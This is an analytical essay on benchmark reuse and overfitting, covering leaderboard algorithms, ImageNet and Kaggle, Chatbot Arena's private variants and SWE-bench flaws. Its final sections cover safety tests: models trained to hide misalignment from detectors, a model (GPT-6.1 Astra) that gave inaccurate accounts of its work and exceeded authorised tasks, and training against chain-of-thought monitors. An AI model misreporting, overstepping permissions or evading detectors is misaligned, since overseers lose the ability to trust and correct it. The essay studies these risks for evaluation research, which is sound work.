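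In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery. When Dwork and colleagues added 20 attributes that were related to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier. But they used a looser setting than their proof calls for, and they warn that the proof's values are not meant for direct use. For an error of 5 points, 95% confidence and 1,000 questions, the formula in the proof requires about 7 million holdout examples, even with a budget of one.

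The proof does not require the first estimate to come from training data. An AI developer could instead submit the score from its own development evaluation, and an assurance tester could reply with a number only when the hidden test score did not match. The developer would then learn little about the hidden test as long as its own tests were reliable, and the tester would find out when they stopped being reliable.

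### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt had the narrower goal of keeping a leaderboard's best score accurate. Their Ladder algorithm publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by more than a set step. Suppose the step is one percentage point and the best score is 80%. If the next submission scores 80.6%, the competitor still sees 80% and cannot tell whether the change helped a little or made things worse. If it scores 81.4%, the leaderboard shows 81%, rounded to the nearest step.

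Starting from 80%, the published score can rise at most 20 times, however many submissions there are. The leaderboard's history therefore takes few bits to write down, and the same counting argument applies. Blum and Hardt proved that, with high probability, the error in the published best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test labels. In the random-answer attack, going from 100 submissions to 1,000 roughly triples the error on an ordinary leaderboard, but raises the Ladder's error limit by only about 6% if the test has 1,000 labels.

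The paper also gives a version that sets its own step by testing whether each improvement is larger than chance would explain. This version showed only a small bias against an attack adapted to exploit it. Blum and Hardt then reran a real Kaggle competition on judging photographs, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder's rankings were very close to Kaggle's. Because little overfitting had occurred in that competition, the rerun is better evidence that the Ladder does little harm to honest competitors than that it protects against dishonest ones.

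Later work found weaknesses in the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that an attacker can get around a Ladder that tracks each competitor's best score separately by opening a new account for each submission. It also calculates that guaranteeing an error of one percentage point would take about a million test examples. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that works within the rules. The Ladder reveals a real score whenever someone sets a record, so the attacker adds one candidate predictor at a time and keeps whichever one caused the latest jump. In a simulation with meaningless data, all ten predictors chosen this way matched the secret labels by chance.

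The Ladder is also poorly suited to release decisions, because if a new model is less safe than an earlier one, the leaderboard repeats the earlier model's score.

### Years of reuse on ImageNet and Kaggle

The best evidence from computer vision and from competitions suggests that most reused tests remain reliable, even though few developers have used either algorithm.

ImageNet, a photograph-labelling benchmark, helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, when an eight-layer neural network easily beat other methods on it (Quanta Magazine). By 2019 researchers had been using ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10 for about a decade, and commonly adjusted their models directly on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet they took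 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions. They collected 2,000 images for CIFAR-10.

Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Random sampling could explain only about one point of the drop. The models might have been overfitted to the old images, or the new images might have been harder.

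Recht and colleagues checked whether reusing a test had inflated scores by comparing older models with newer ones, which researchers had built after many more rounds of feedback from the same test. If the newer models' higher scores were partly luck on the old images, their gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead the gains grew, with each 10-point improvement on the old images corresponding to about 11 points on the new ones for ImageNet and about 17 for CIFAR-10. The order of the models hardly changed. The top ImageNet model came third on the new images, and AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, came 64th on both.

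Harder photographs could explain the drop. Crowd workers had looked at grids of photographs and picked out those that showed a given object, such as a particular breed of dog. Recht and colleagues made three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how often workers had picked them. When an average of 73% of workers had picked each photograph, models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test. At 85% they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 93%, 2.1 points higher. A small change in selection thus moved scores by about 14 points.

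Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out every kind of overfitting. If reuse had inflated all the scores by about the same amount, the models' ranking and gains would look just as they do. The drop would matter under a fixed standard, whatever its cause. The top ImageNet model scored 82.9% on the old images and 72.2% on the new ones, so it would have met an 80% requirement only on the old images.

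Kaggle's competitions allow a cleaner comparison because Kaggle usually divides each test at random into a public part, used for the scores competitors see during the contest, and a private part, used to decide the winner. The two parts should be equally difficult, so a higher score on the public part suggests overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

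Public and private scores agreed closely in most contests. Even among the top tenth of submissions in the largest contests, the gap was at most about one percentage point. Statistical tests found more small gaps than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. The few large gaps came mostly from contests with a faulty split or very little test data. One public test had only 90 examples, and another contest used recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples.

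In the largest of these contests, competitors made 35,247 submissions against a public test of 249,344 examples. If everyone had seen every score to five decimal places, the worst-case error from the formula above would be about 90 percentage points. The actual public and private scores were almost identical, so the error in practice can be far smaller than the worst case.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, says its authors were "deeply surprised" that so much reuse had done so little damage. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), however, warns that competitors can easily overfit the public leaderboard. Its charts highlight the contests with the largest average gaps, so they show that serious overfitting can happen, but not that it is typical.

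### Why reuse did so little harm

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may apply the Ladder's rule themselves. If they pay attention only when a new model clearly beats the previous best, most test results have no effect on what they build next. Those results leak no information about the test into later models, even though the researchers have seen them.

Recht and colleagues add that researchers could choose from only a narrow range of models. They all trained on the same fixed set of images with similar methods, and they didn't test models that did badly on the training data. Unlike an attacker, who can submit any list of answers, a researcher can submit only those a trained model produces. Mania and colleagues found that ImageNet models share errors, which fits this explanation. They add that better models leave less room for chance differences, so a test can become harder to overfit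 as the field improves.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested the idea directly by using test data to choose models, which textbooks forbid. They trained 36,000 models with different settings, such as how fast the model learns and how long it trains. For each group of 30 candidates, they picked one winner using validation data and another using test data, then compared the two winners' test scores.

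Choosing on the test data inflated the scores, but usually by less than the scores varied between repeats of the experiment with new data splits and random starting points. On CIFAR-10, the two methods gave the same result in 48% of runs, nearly always because they had picked the same model. The ranking of the models barely changed as long as they were all treated the same way.

The study included small language models of 12 million to 142 million parameters. On a test of recognising paraphrases, the two methods agreed in only 13% of runs, and for four of the eight models the inflation was slightly larger than the normal variation. Fregonara and colleagues drew their settings at random before looking at any scores. Their result is therefore good evidence about choosing among candidates, but weaker evidence about teams that study each result and design the next model in response.

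### Do these findings apply to large language models?

Tests of large language models lack several of the conditions that protected ImageNet and Kaggle, and they are often much smaller. The ARC Prize, a competition in solving abstract puzzles, had a private test of 100 tasks. A test of that size has a margin of error of 13.6 points even on its first use. By 2024 the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on those tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which calls repeated reporting of scores a slow information leak.

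Language model developers can also change their training data more freely. ImageNet researchers mostly had to work with the same training images, while the team in the Monday routine writes new training material for whatever its model got wrong. That gives the team many more ways to fit a particular test, so the explanation based on a narrow range of models is weaker here.

Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that reporting several scores instead of one can undo the protection of the Ladder. ImageNet researchers mainly competed on one figure, but developers of language models look at separate results for coding, mathematics, safety, cost and much else. Suppose a leaderboard covers law and medicine, and users decide how much each should count. A model that sets no overall record may still be the best choice for someone who cares mostly about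 law, so the leaderboard has to reveal something about it. With many subjects, a large share of submissions can be the best for somebody, and the leaderboard then has to reveal something about each of them.

Allouah and Duchi calculate how large a test must be to keep the best scores accurate in the worst case. With one overall score, or any fixed number of subjects, the required size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. It grows with the square root of the number of submissions if users can weight the subjects as they like and the number of subjects grows at least in proportion to that logarithm. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten. The result holds even if the leaderboard names only the approximate winner and publishes no scores.

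They also attacked saved results from four real collections of language model tests: LiveBench, the Open LLM Leaderboard and two versions of HELM. The attack resembled the majority vote on random answers. They took two existing models with different strengths and created thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigned each question to one of the two. They kept the routers that the leaderboard feedback favoured and combined them by majority vote, then tested the combined router on questions they had held back.

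They ran the attack with two kinds of feedback. In one, the leaderboard showed a router's score only when it set an overall record. In the other, it showed a router's results on every subject unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. The combined router was a false winner if it came first on the reused questions but not on the held-back ones. On average, this happened in 48.5% of trials with overall scores and 95.2% with results by subject. The router did not come first on the held-back questions in any trial.

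A Ladder-like rule reduced false winners, but less when the leaderboard gave results by subject. On one version of HELM, Allouah and Duchi required a submission to improve by more than half a percentage point before the leaderboard revealed anything. The share of trials with a false winner fell to 8.4% with overall scores but remained at 66.8% with results by subject. A stricter rule would reduce false winners further but would also hide some real improvements.

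The attack took 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, and its only purpose was to inflate the score. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Their work weakens the argument that language model tests must be safe to reuse because ImageNet was, but it does not show that developers' reported scores are inflated.

Contamination makes it hard to study the effect of reusing a test's scores. Much of the evidence against language model benchmarks in *Line Goes Up?* (2025) concerns models that had memorised test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some recent models could reproduce complete questions and reference answers from public benchmarks even before the final stages of training. Giving them no credit for the leaked items lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking. A model that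 does worse on new questions than on old public ones may have seen the old ones in training, so nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from repeated use of the scores.

A secret test avoids some of that confusion, and its owner can check for overfitting as Kaggle does, by splitting the questions at random and withholding the results from one half until the end. But the check needs a lot of questions. If a model's true accuracy is 80% and each half has 500 questions, chance alone will often produce a gap of 2 or 3 points between the halves, so only a gap of about 5 points would be convincing evidence of overfitting. With 5,000 questions in each half, a gap of a little under 2 points would be convincing.

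## What happened to Chatbot Arena and SWE-bench Verified?

AI companies have widely advertised their models' scores on Chatbot Arena and SWE-bench Verified. On Arena, visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers. On SWE-bench Verified, models repair faults in real software. Both scores became hard to trust, for different reasons. The tests had looked hard to overfit because Arena's visitors can ask new questions every day and models are not shown the checks that will grade their SWE-bench repairs.

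### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Researchers from several universities, including the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. By early 2025 visitors had cast about three million votes.

If Arena simply counted wins, a model could do well by meeting weak opponents. It therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports. Each AI model *i* has a strength β*ᵢ*, and the probability that it beats model *j* is:

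P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(β*ⱼ* − β*ᵢ*))

Arena estimates each model's strength, β, by finding the values that make the observed votes most probable. It then converts them to a more readable scale on which one unit of β is worth about 174 points. A model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%. After n votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating's standard error is roughly 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Many models have similar ratings, so a change of a few points can move a model several places.

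The calculation assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how the model performs. A company breaks that assumption if it tries several versions in private and publishes only the best score. Luck tends to inflate the best of several scores, as it does when a team picks its highest-scoring checkpoint.

### Meta's 27 private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Because the records left out unreleased models, the researchers also ran 5,864 contests of their own between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, but found none from academic labs. These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker.

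Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Programmer Simon Willison's *Llama 4* quotes Meta's announcement that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Arena. That score put it in second place. But the downloadable version of Maverick was different, and it ranked only 32nd when Arena added it, according to TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta explained that it had tuned the experimental version for conversation.

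Arena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a model customised to appeal to human voters. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models. Meta had also put "Experimental" in the model's name. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

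Luck could explain only a little of Maverick's high rating. If Meta had submitted 27 identical models and collected 3,000 votes on each, the best would have scored about 13 points too high on average. The bigger problem was that Meta advertised the score of a model that people could not download. Some of that model's appeal also came from its presentation. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the model fell from second place to fifth when Arena adjusted for style.

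### How much private testing can add

Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests several variants and keeps the one with the highest rating. Their paper gives two inconsistent results. In a summary of the findings, testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text and an appendix, testing 20 raises it by about 50.

The gain depends heavily on how much the variants differ in quality. In the paper's formula, 20 variants produce a gain of about 50 points if their true ratings have a standard deviation of about 20 points. A gain of 100 points from only ten variants would require a standard deviation more than twice as large. In *Our response*, Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the standard deviation arbitrarily. It estimated the actual effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink as new votes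 arrived.

The two sides were largely measuring different things. If variants differ in quality, a company that picks the highest scorer will usually get one that voters prefer. With 3,000 votes on each variant, only about 5 of the 50 points in the simulation would come from luck. Arena said that helping companies find their best models was good, and that any substantial gain had to come from a better model.

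That rebuts the claim that the published ratings are badly inflated, but it doesn't make the competition fair. A company that submits 27 variants can find out which one voters prefer, which a company with only one submission has to guess. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues showed that a company could use this advantage to overtake a stronger rival even if its own models were weaker on average.

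They also tried it on the real Arena by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the AI company Cohere, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. Each margin was about 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. But a company that could discard the lower score would gain from that noise. The researchers kept the trial small to avoid wasting volunteers' votes, so it can't show how much companies usually gain.

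Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing Arena was showing one of Cohere's models to voters less often than rivals' models. Arena answered that any company could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI.

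### Where the "112%" comes from

The 112% figure in this paper comes from an experiment on training, though people often quote it as what companies could gain by hiding their worse scores. Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model the same amount of further training. Arena material made up 0% of the first copy's training data, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's.

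They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. An AI judge compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the second 42.7% and the third 49.9%, which is 112% higher than the first.

If Arena's voters shared the AI judge's preferences, that improvement would be worth about 200 rating points, far more than luck could add. But nobody tested the three copies on Arena, and Arena objected that ArenaHard involves no human votes. Singh and colleagues noted that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that figure comes from models in general. Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt that the correlation would hold for models trained on Arena data.

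The training did not improve the copies' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains were specific to Arena. This evidence is fairly weak, because a chatbot can get better at answering everyday requests without learning more law or chemistry. The experiment still shows that Arena data can greatly improve results on Arena-like prompts.

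Some companies had much more of this data than others. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends it, while a developer whose model is hosted elsewhere could request only 20% of the data Arena collected on that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. The data also helps a developer predict future prompts. About 7% of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

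### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every submission's score, limit private variants, treat companies more equally when removing models, show models to voters more fairly, and list the models it had removed. By their count, Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can distort the ratings because the mix of prompts changes over time. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and the rating of a model removed before that increase could not reflect how well it would have handled the additional Russian prompts.

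Arena adopted some of these proposals. Its rules already let companies test unreleased models anonymously, and the September 2025 version (LMArena, 2025) stated that every company could test several variants and promised a public list of retired models. Under the April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (Arena, 2026), each public model usually has about the same chance of being shown to voters. A company that wants a rating just before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model if it turns out to be different. This rule addresses the kind of substitution that happened with Llama 4.

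Arena now also marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. New votes reduce the effect of luck on the score, but only gradually if Arena combines them with the old ones. An 11-point error from 3,000 votes would still be about 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes.

Arena did not adopt the two proposals aimed most directly at private testing. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, sets no fixed limit on private variants and does not require companies to publish their results. Willison had criticised Arena's first reply to the paper on this point, arguing that publishing only the released model's score still lets companies pick their best-scoring variant and hides useful information about their other attempts.

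Arena also gives companies conversation data from their unreleased models to help them improve, so it is a development evaluation for these companies as well as a public ranking. In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures unauthorised actions and deception by AI agents, according to its *Product Changelog*. If companies can privately try several variants of a model on that index too, they could choose one that looks safe partly by luck.

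### The rise of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. A model gets a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to repair the code. The grader then runs two sets of automated checks. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other tests whether the repair has broken anything else. The model never sees these checks during the test, but both the checks and the human programmers' repairs are public on GitHub.

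Some tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair. One required a fix to produce a specific warning message that the task description did not mention. OpenAI and the test's creators had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one. The review rejected 68% of them, and OpenAI released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set contained a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if reviewers had removed impossible ones.

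OpenAI warned from the start that models trained on web text had probably already seen some of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

### Why OpenAI withdrew it

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI said that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks, or 59.4%. OpenAI had deliberately chosen tasks that a strong model often failed, so this rate does not apply to the whole test. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500.

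In 49 of the tasks, the checks required details missing from the description. For example, one set of checks looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In 26 others, the checks tested for additional features. One task described a single fault in a mathematics program, but its checks came from a repair that had fixed three faults.

OpenAI also looked for contamination. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns on each task, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini did this for one task given only the task's ID number.

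The two problems made each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the software had introduced this setting around version 4.1. A model trained without that detail could understand the problem just as well and still fail.

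If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible to solve from their descriptions, no model could score above 83.6% without remembering or guessing unstated requirements. By September 2026 leading models were scoring between 80% and 95%, according to Morph, a company that sells AI coding tools. The highest scores therefore suggest that models did so, unless OpenAI's reviewers judged some of the tasks too harshly. Epoch AI, which had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contained errors, now labels the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

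### The same problems in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI built it from longer, more realistic tasks, some of them from private code. OpenAI found less contamination in the public part, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory.

The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI also audited this test. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher, who made the final decision, found 200 broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation to use the test.

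Some of the new faults raised models' scores instead of lowering them. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers most often judged that the checks were too weak, so an incomplete repair could pass. The human review for SWE-bench Verified had concentrated on checks that rejected good answers. OpenAI's later audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it would tend to miss tasks that were too easy to pass.

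### How much of the improvement was real?

Broken tasks alone cannot explain the rise on SWE-bench Pro. The best model scored 80.3%, which means it solved about 587 tasks. Even if it passed all 249 that the engineers called broken, it must have solved at least 338 others. The model that scored 23.3% solved about 170 tasks, so the number of apparently sound tasks solved rose by at least 168, or 23 percentage points.

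Models may have solved some of those tasks from memory. Morph reports that in September 2026 Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the top model in Scale's own tests, scored 61.5% on public tasks and 51.5% on tasks from private commercial code. Contamination could explain this gap, but so could harder private tasks, just as harder photographs explained much of the drop on the new ImageNet test. Nobody has established how many points contamination added to either SWE-bench score.

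Scores also depend on the test setup. Epoch AI improved its scaffold, test environment and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and models' scores rose significantly. On SWE-bench Pro, Morph's highest company-reported score was 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5, while Scale's highest score was 61.5%. The companies' choice of scaffold probably explains some of that difference, but the two scores are for different models, so the effect of the setup alone is unclear.

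Developers also had reason to train their models on similar bug-fixing tasks, and the available evidence cannot distinguish the effects of that training from general improvement in programming. Models that succeed at fixing small Python bugs may not do as well on a large private codebase in another language.

A repair can pass an uncontaminated test and still not be ready to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed repairs that had passed the automated checks and said they would not have added many of them to the software. Keeping the test secret would not have screened out those repairs, because the same checks would still have accepted them.

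### Would the proposed reforms help?

Publishing every Arena submission would help readers account for luck. If they knew that a company had tested 27 similar variants with 3,000 votes each, they could expect the best rating to be up to about 13 points too high. They could also see how much the variants differed. But companies would have to reveal results for unfinished products, and some might stop testing on Arena and compare variants privately on ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge.

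A limit on private variants would reduce both the luck and the unequal access to voters. With three identical variants instead of 27, the best rating would on average be about 5 points too high instead of 13. But the limit has to apply to the whole period before a launch. In one version of their proposal, Singh and colleagues suggest a maximum of three at a time, which would let a company test 27 variants in nine rounds. Their fuller recommendation limits the total for each launch.

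Neither reform would stop a company from training on Arena prompts and votes. Arena could share less of that data, but a company would still see every prompt sent to models on its own servers. New questions help only if they differ enough from the old ones.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every coding leaderboard come with an audit trail listing the results of human reviews, any requirements missing from the task descriptions, the precautions against leaks and the remaining uncertainty. It also recommends a separate score for any part of the test that is more reliable than the rest. OpenAI's audits do not meet this standard because the company published its overall findings but did not say which tasks it considered broken, so other researchers cannot recalculate models' scores without those tasks.

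An audit trail would have revealed the faults in SWE-bench Verified much earlier, but it would not remove contamination. Publishing the missing requirements could worsen contamination, because later models might learn them in training. Full publication is therefore safest for tests that are already public or that nobody plans to use again.

OpenAI has called for more privately written tests, which models are less likely to have seen. But a private test can have the same faults as a public one. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.5's score of 73.1% on an internal coding test without explaining what the test contained or how anyone had checked it. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because it had access to the tasks, which outsiders don't have for the internal test.

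## Is tuning to a safety test different from tuning to a capability test?

A company that tunes a model too closely to a coding test will soon hear from programmers who find the model disappointing. Ordinary use provides a much weaker check on safety. A model may deceive its users only in rare situations, or help with a weapon only if someone asks in the right way, and people may not notice until the model has done harm. The people who decide on release therefore have less other evidence to alert them if a safety score is wrong.

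A model that practises school mathematics for a test usually gets better at school mathematics, but a model trained to pass a safety test may learn to hide the fault the test was designed to find instead of learning the behaviour its developers want. The risk of this depends largely on whether the developer trains the model against the test or uses the test only to reject models.

### Rejecting models and patching them

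An aligned model reliably tries to do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Developers cannot observe this directly, so they test for signs of misalignment, such as false reports about completed work. Matt MacDermott's 2025 essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* compares two ways of using such a test with a simple example.

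Suppose a developer has many ideas for training a model, but only 10% of them produce an aligned one. The developer's test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it. If the model fails, the developer throws it away and trains a new one using another idea. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

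Now suppose the developer makes passing the test part of the training. MacDermott assumes the test is easy to circumvent, so a slight change would let a misaligned model that fails the test pass it while remaining misaligned. Training would probably make that change. Every model would then pass, and the chance that a given model is aligned would still be about 10%.

MacDermott compares this to offering a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If you ask strangers to translate a sentence, most of those who succeed will speak French, but anyone can look up the translation if you first put up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize.

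Real developers may do some of each, repairing some failing models and abandoning others. Let *h* be the share of failing models, aligned or not, that the developer patches until they pass. It discards the rest. If a patch changes the test result but not the model's alignment, the shares of all models that end up passing are:

Aligned: 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.1*h*) = 0.09 + 0.01*h*

Misaligned: 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9*h*) = 0.09 + 0.81*h*

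The chance that a passing model is aligned is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

P(aligned | passes) = (0.09 + 0.01*h*) / (0.18 + 0.82*h*)

| Share of failures patched (*h*) | Aligned models that pass, per 1,000 | Misaligned models that pass, per 1,000 | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Models trained for each pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 91 | 171 | 35% | 3.8 |
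| 0.5 | 95 | 495 | 16% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 10% | 1.0 |

The chance falls quickly because 810 of the 820 failing models are misaligned, so almost every patch adds a misaligned model to those that pass. A developer might patch anyway because discarding every failure means training between five and six models, on average, to get one that passes (last column).

The assumption that patches never help is harsh. If a patch aligns a misaligned model with probability *g*, then a patched model is aligned with probability (10 + 810*g*)/820, which reaches 50% when *g* is about 0.49. Patching therefore does not reduce reliability if it aligns about half of the misaligned models. But the test cannot show whether it has, because every patched model passes.

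### What OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after its tests found that the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. The model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Such persistence helps an agent overcome obstacles but can also lead it to exceed its permissions.

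OpenAI cancelled the release, which looks like discarding. But according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it also planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, which could be patching. GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) leaves open whether OpenAI built it from the rejected model. Outsiders cannot tell how strong the new model's results are as evidence without knowing whether it was and how OpenAI chose its fixes.

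OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. That resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. Finding this fault is mildly reassuring about the test, because a developer that had trained its model until the test found nothing would have had no such problem to report.

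After finding that the new models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) less well, OpenAI also adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. This patch is easier to justify because refusing a dangerous request is the behaviour people want, and testers can check whether the fix also works on new prompts. A patch for false reports is harder to check because it might teach the model to write more convincing false reports.

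### When starting afresh does not help

MacDermott's 50% assumes that each training idea succeeds or fails independently. In practice, many of the ideas come from the same people, and one attempt may differ from the next by only a few settings. At the opposite extreme, suppose there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none does, while the test's errors remain independent from model to model. A model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned, but that chance falls to 10% if one earlier model failed and to about 1% if two did.

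A developer in that position who keeps producing models until one passes will end up with an aligned model only 10% of the time, just as if it had trained against the test. The people deciding on release therefore need to know how many earlier models failed. Arena's readers had a similar problem when companies tested several private variants and published only one score.

Aligned models may also be rarer than one in ten, and tests may be worse at telling them from misaligned ones. MacDermott grants that if 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, rejecting the models that fail raises the chance of getting an aligned model from 1% to just 2%.

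Developers also use past failures to choose what to try next, which can help. If models trained in a certain way keep failing, the developer can abandon that method and improve its odds with the next model. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that researchers could use a detector to study ways of preventing misalignment, by repeatedly changing their methods or even training against the detector, and that a more robust detector would make this more useful.

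But the developer may also learn, without meaning to, which methods produce faults the detector misses. MacDermott accepts that choosing ideas by their test results can cause overfitting, but considers this a much smaller problem than training directly against the test. Evidence from ImageNet supports that view for ordinary image models, but supports it less strongly for a team that designs each model around the last one's failures. If such a team's results improve, only a measure the team has not been using can show whether the model has improved or the detector has stopped working.

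### Which measures to train on and which to keep back

Refusing to train on any measure of alignment would be impractical. Developers already train on imperfect ones, such as a reward model's scores. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that this has worked fairly well so far. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

The essay's author would train on some measures and keep others only for evaluation, but warns that training rewards misbehaviour that is harder to detect as well as good behaviour. The essay cites a study by the research group FAR whose title says that lie detectors "can either Induce Honesty or Evasion".

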